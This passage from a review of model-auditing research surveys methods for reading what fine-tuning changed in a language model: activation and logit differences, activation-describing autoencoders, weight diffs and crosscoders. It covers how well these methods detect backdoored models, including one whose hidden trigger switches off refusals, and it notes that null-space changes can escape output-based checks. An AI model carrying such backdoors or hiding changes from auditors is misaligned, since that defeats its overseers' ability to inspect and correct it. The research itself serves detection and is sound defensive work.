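A distance shows that a model has changed but not how. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the average difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning often reveals what it was fine-tuned on, even when the test text is unrelated. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through each model before and after fine-tuning, took the activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. They translated the average difference into related words, and added it to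 the fine-tuned model's activations to see what text resulted. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary", and one trained on risky financial advice produced "stocks" and "risk".

An AI agent used these results to try to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had been trained for. It could also send up to five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the broad purpose of 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for the best agent that could only chat with them, even with 50 prompts. It did much worse on details, reaching one of the top two grades for 30 per cent of the models.

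The method works best on narrow training. Fine-tuning a model to be a general chat assistant left little or no readable trace. When Minder, Slocum and colleagues mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent's average score exceeded the grade for identifying the broad topic. They think the traces are a kind of overfitting, in which the model learns to constantly represent the topic because every training example is about it.

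These experiments provide little evidence about changes that don't reach the output. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared only the two models' logits and counted which tokens fine-tuning had made more likely across many passages of unrelated text. This method needs no access to the models' internal activity, yet it revealed the purpose of training better than activation differences did at every tested mixture of narrow and ordinary data. What the models learned from fine-tuning was evidently present in their output probabilities, even where it rarely showed in the text they wrote. Comparing logits can't reveal a null-space change, so detecting one would still require activation differences, but neither study tested such a case.

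In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took a model trained to describe activations in plain language and gave it differences between activations instead. In one test, each fine-tuned model was hiding a secret word, and for most of them the descriptions included that word. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt. Activations there don't depend on what the user writes, so a model's owner wouldn't need any test prompts. The method did worse than the best existing methods at detecting models that narrow training had made broadly misaligned.

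The same researchers define a measure of the change's size that is easier to interpret than a raw distance. They scale both versions' activations to the same length, take the squared distance between them, and divide by the typical spread among the original model's activations on neutral prompts. A value of 0 means no change in direction, and 1 means the update moved the activation about as far as activations on neutral prompts usually differ. An owner could use it to compare updates, though a large value doesn't imply a large effect on the output.

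### Changes that mean nothing

Measurements that detect more changes also detect more harmless ones, and few studies report how often. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested this directly in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They built language models with backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular phrase or topic triggers) and compared each model's weights, activations and outputs with those of the original model. For each backdoored model, they also trained a harmless control on the same prompts with normal answers.

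Their best method, which translates changes in the weights into words, ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. None of the methods ranked the related words highly in the controls for a backdoor that made the model repeat a fixed reply, or for two that made it bring up whales. But when the backdoor switched off refusals, the weight-based methods also ranked refusal words in their top hundred for the control, which had simply been trained to refuse. For one version of this backdoor, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. From these rankings, an owner would have learned that training had affected refusals, but not whether anything was wrong.

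Comparing weights requires little or no test text, but the result depends on how the weights are arranged. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, makes the weight difference large in every direction without changing what the model computes.

A measurement can also show a difference that does not exist. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, which gives each latent one direction in the original model and another in the fine-tuned one. Researchers had assumed that fine-tuning introduced a latent's concept if the latent's direction in the original model had a length of almost zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 3,176 such latents for the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, and found that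 most were not specific to the chat model. The training penalty had shrunk a weak direction to zero, or other latents had represented the same concept in the original model. They detected these errors by calculating how much of each supposedly new direction would help to reconstruct the original model's activity. Training crosscoders to keep only the strongest latents, instead of penalising the lengths of their directions, made the errors much rarer.

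Even a real difference may be ordinary drift from continued training. Researchers can test whether a difference matters by undoing it and checking whether the model's output changes. In the study of narrow fine-tuning, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along the average difference with the original model's. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, so the difference did affect the output. For comparison, they replaced activity along differences between natural activations. They didn't use random directions because these might lie close to the null space of the later layers and have almost no effect, whatever the model had learned.

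But undoing a null-space change by definition has no effect on the output, so anyone relying on this test would dismiss the changes that the other measurements are needed to find. An owner who finds a large change with no effect can test more inputs, as well as later tokens because of cases like Gemma's second digit. Even then, the owner can't rule out that the change matters in an untested case.
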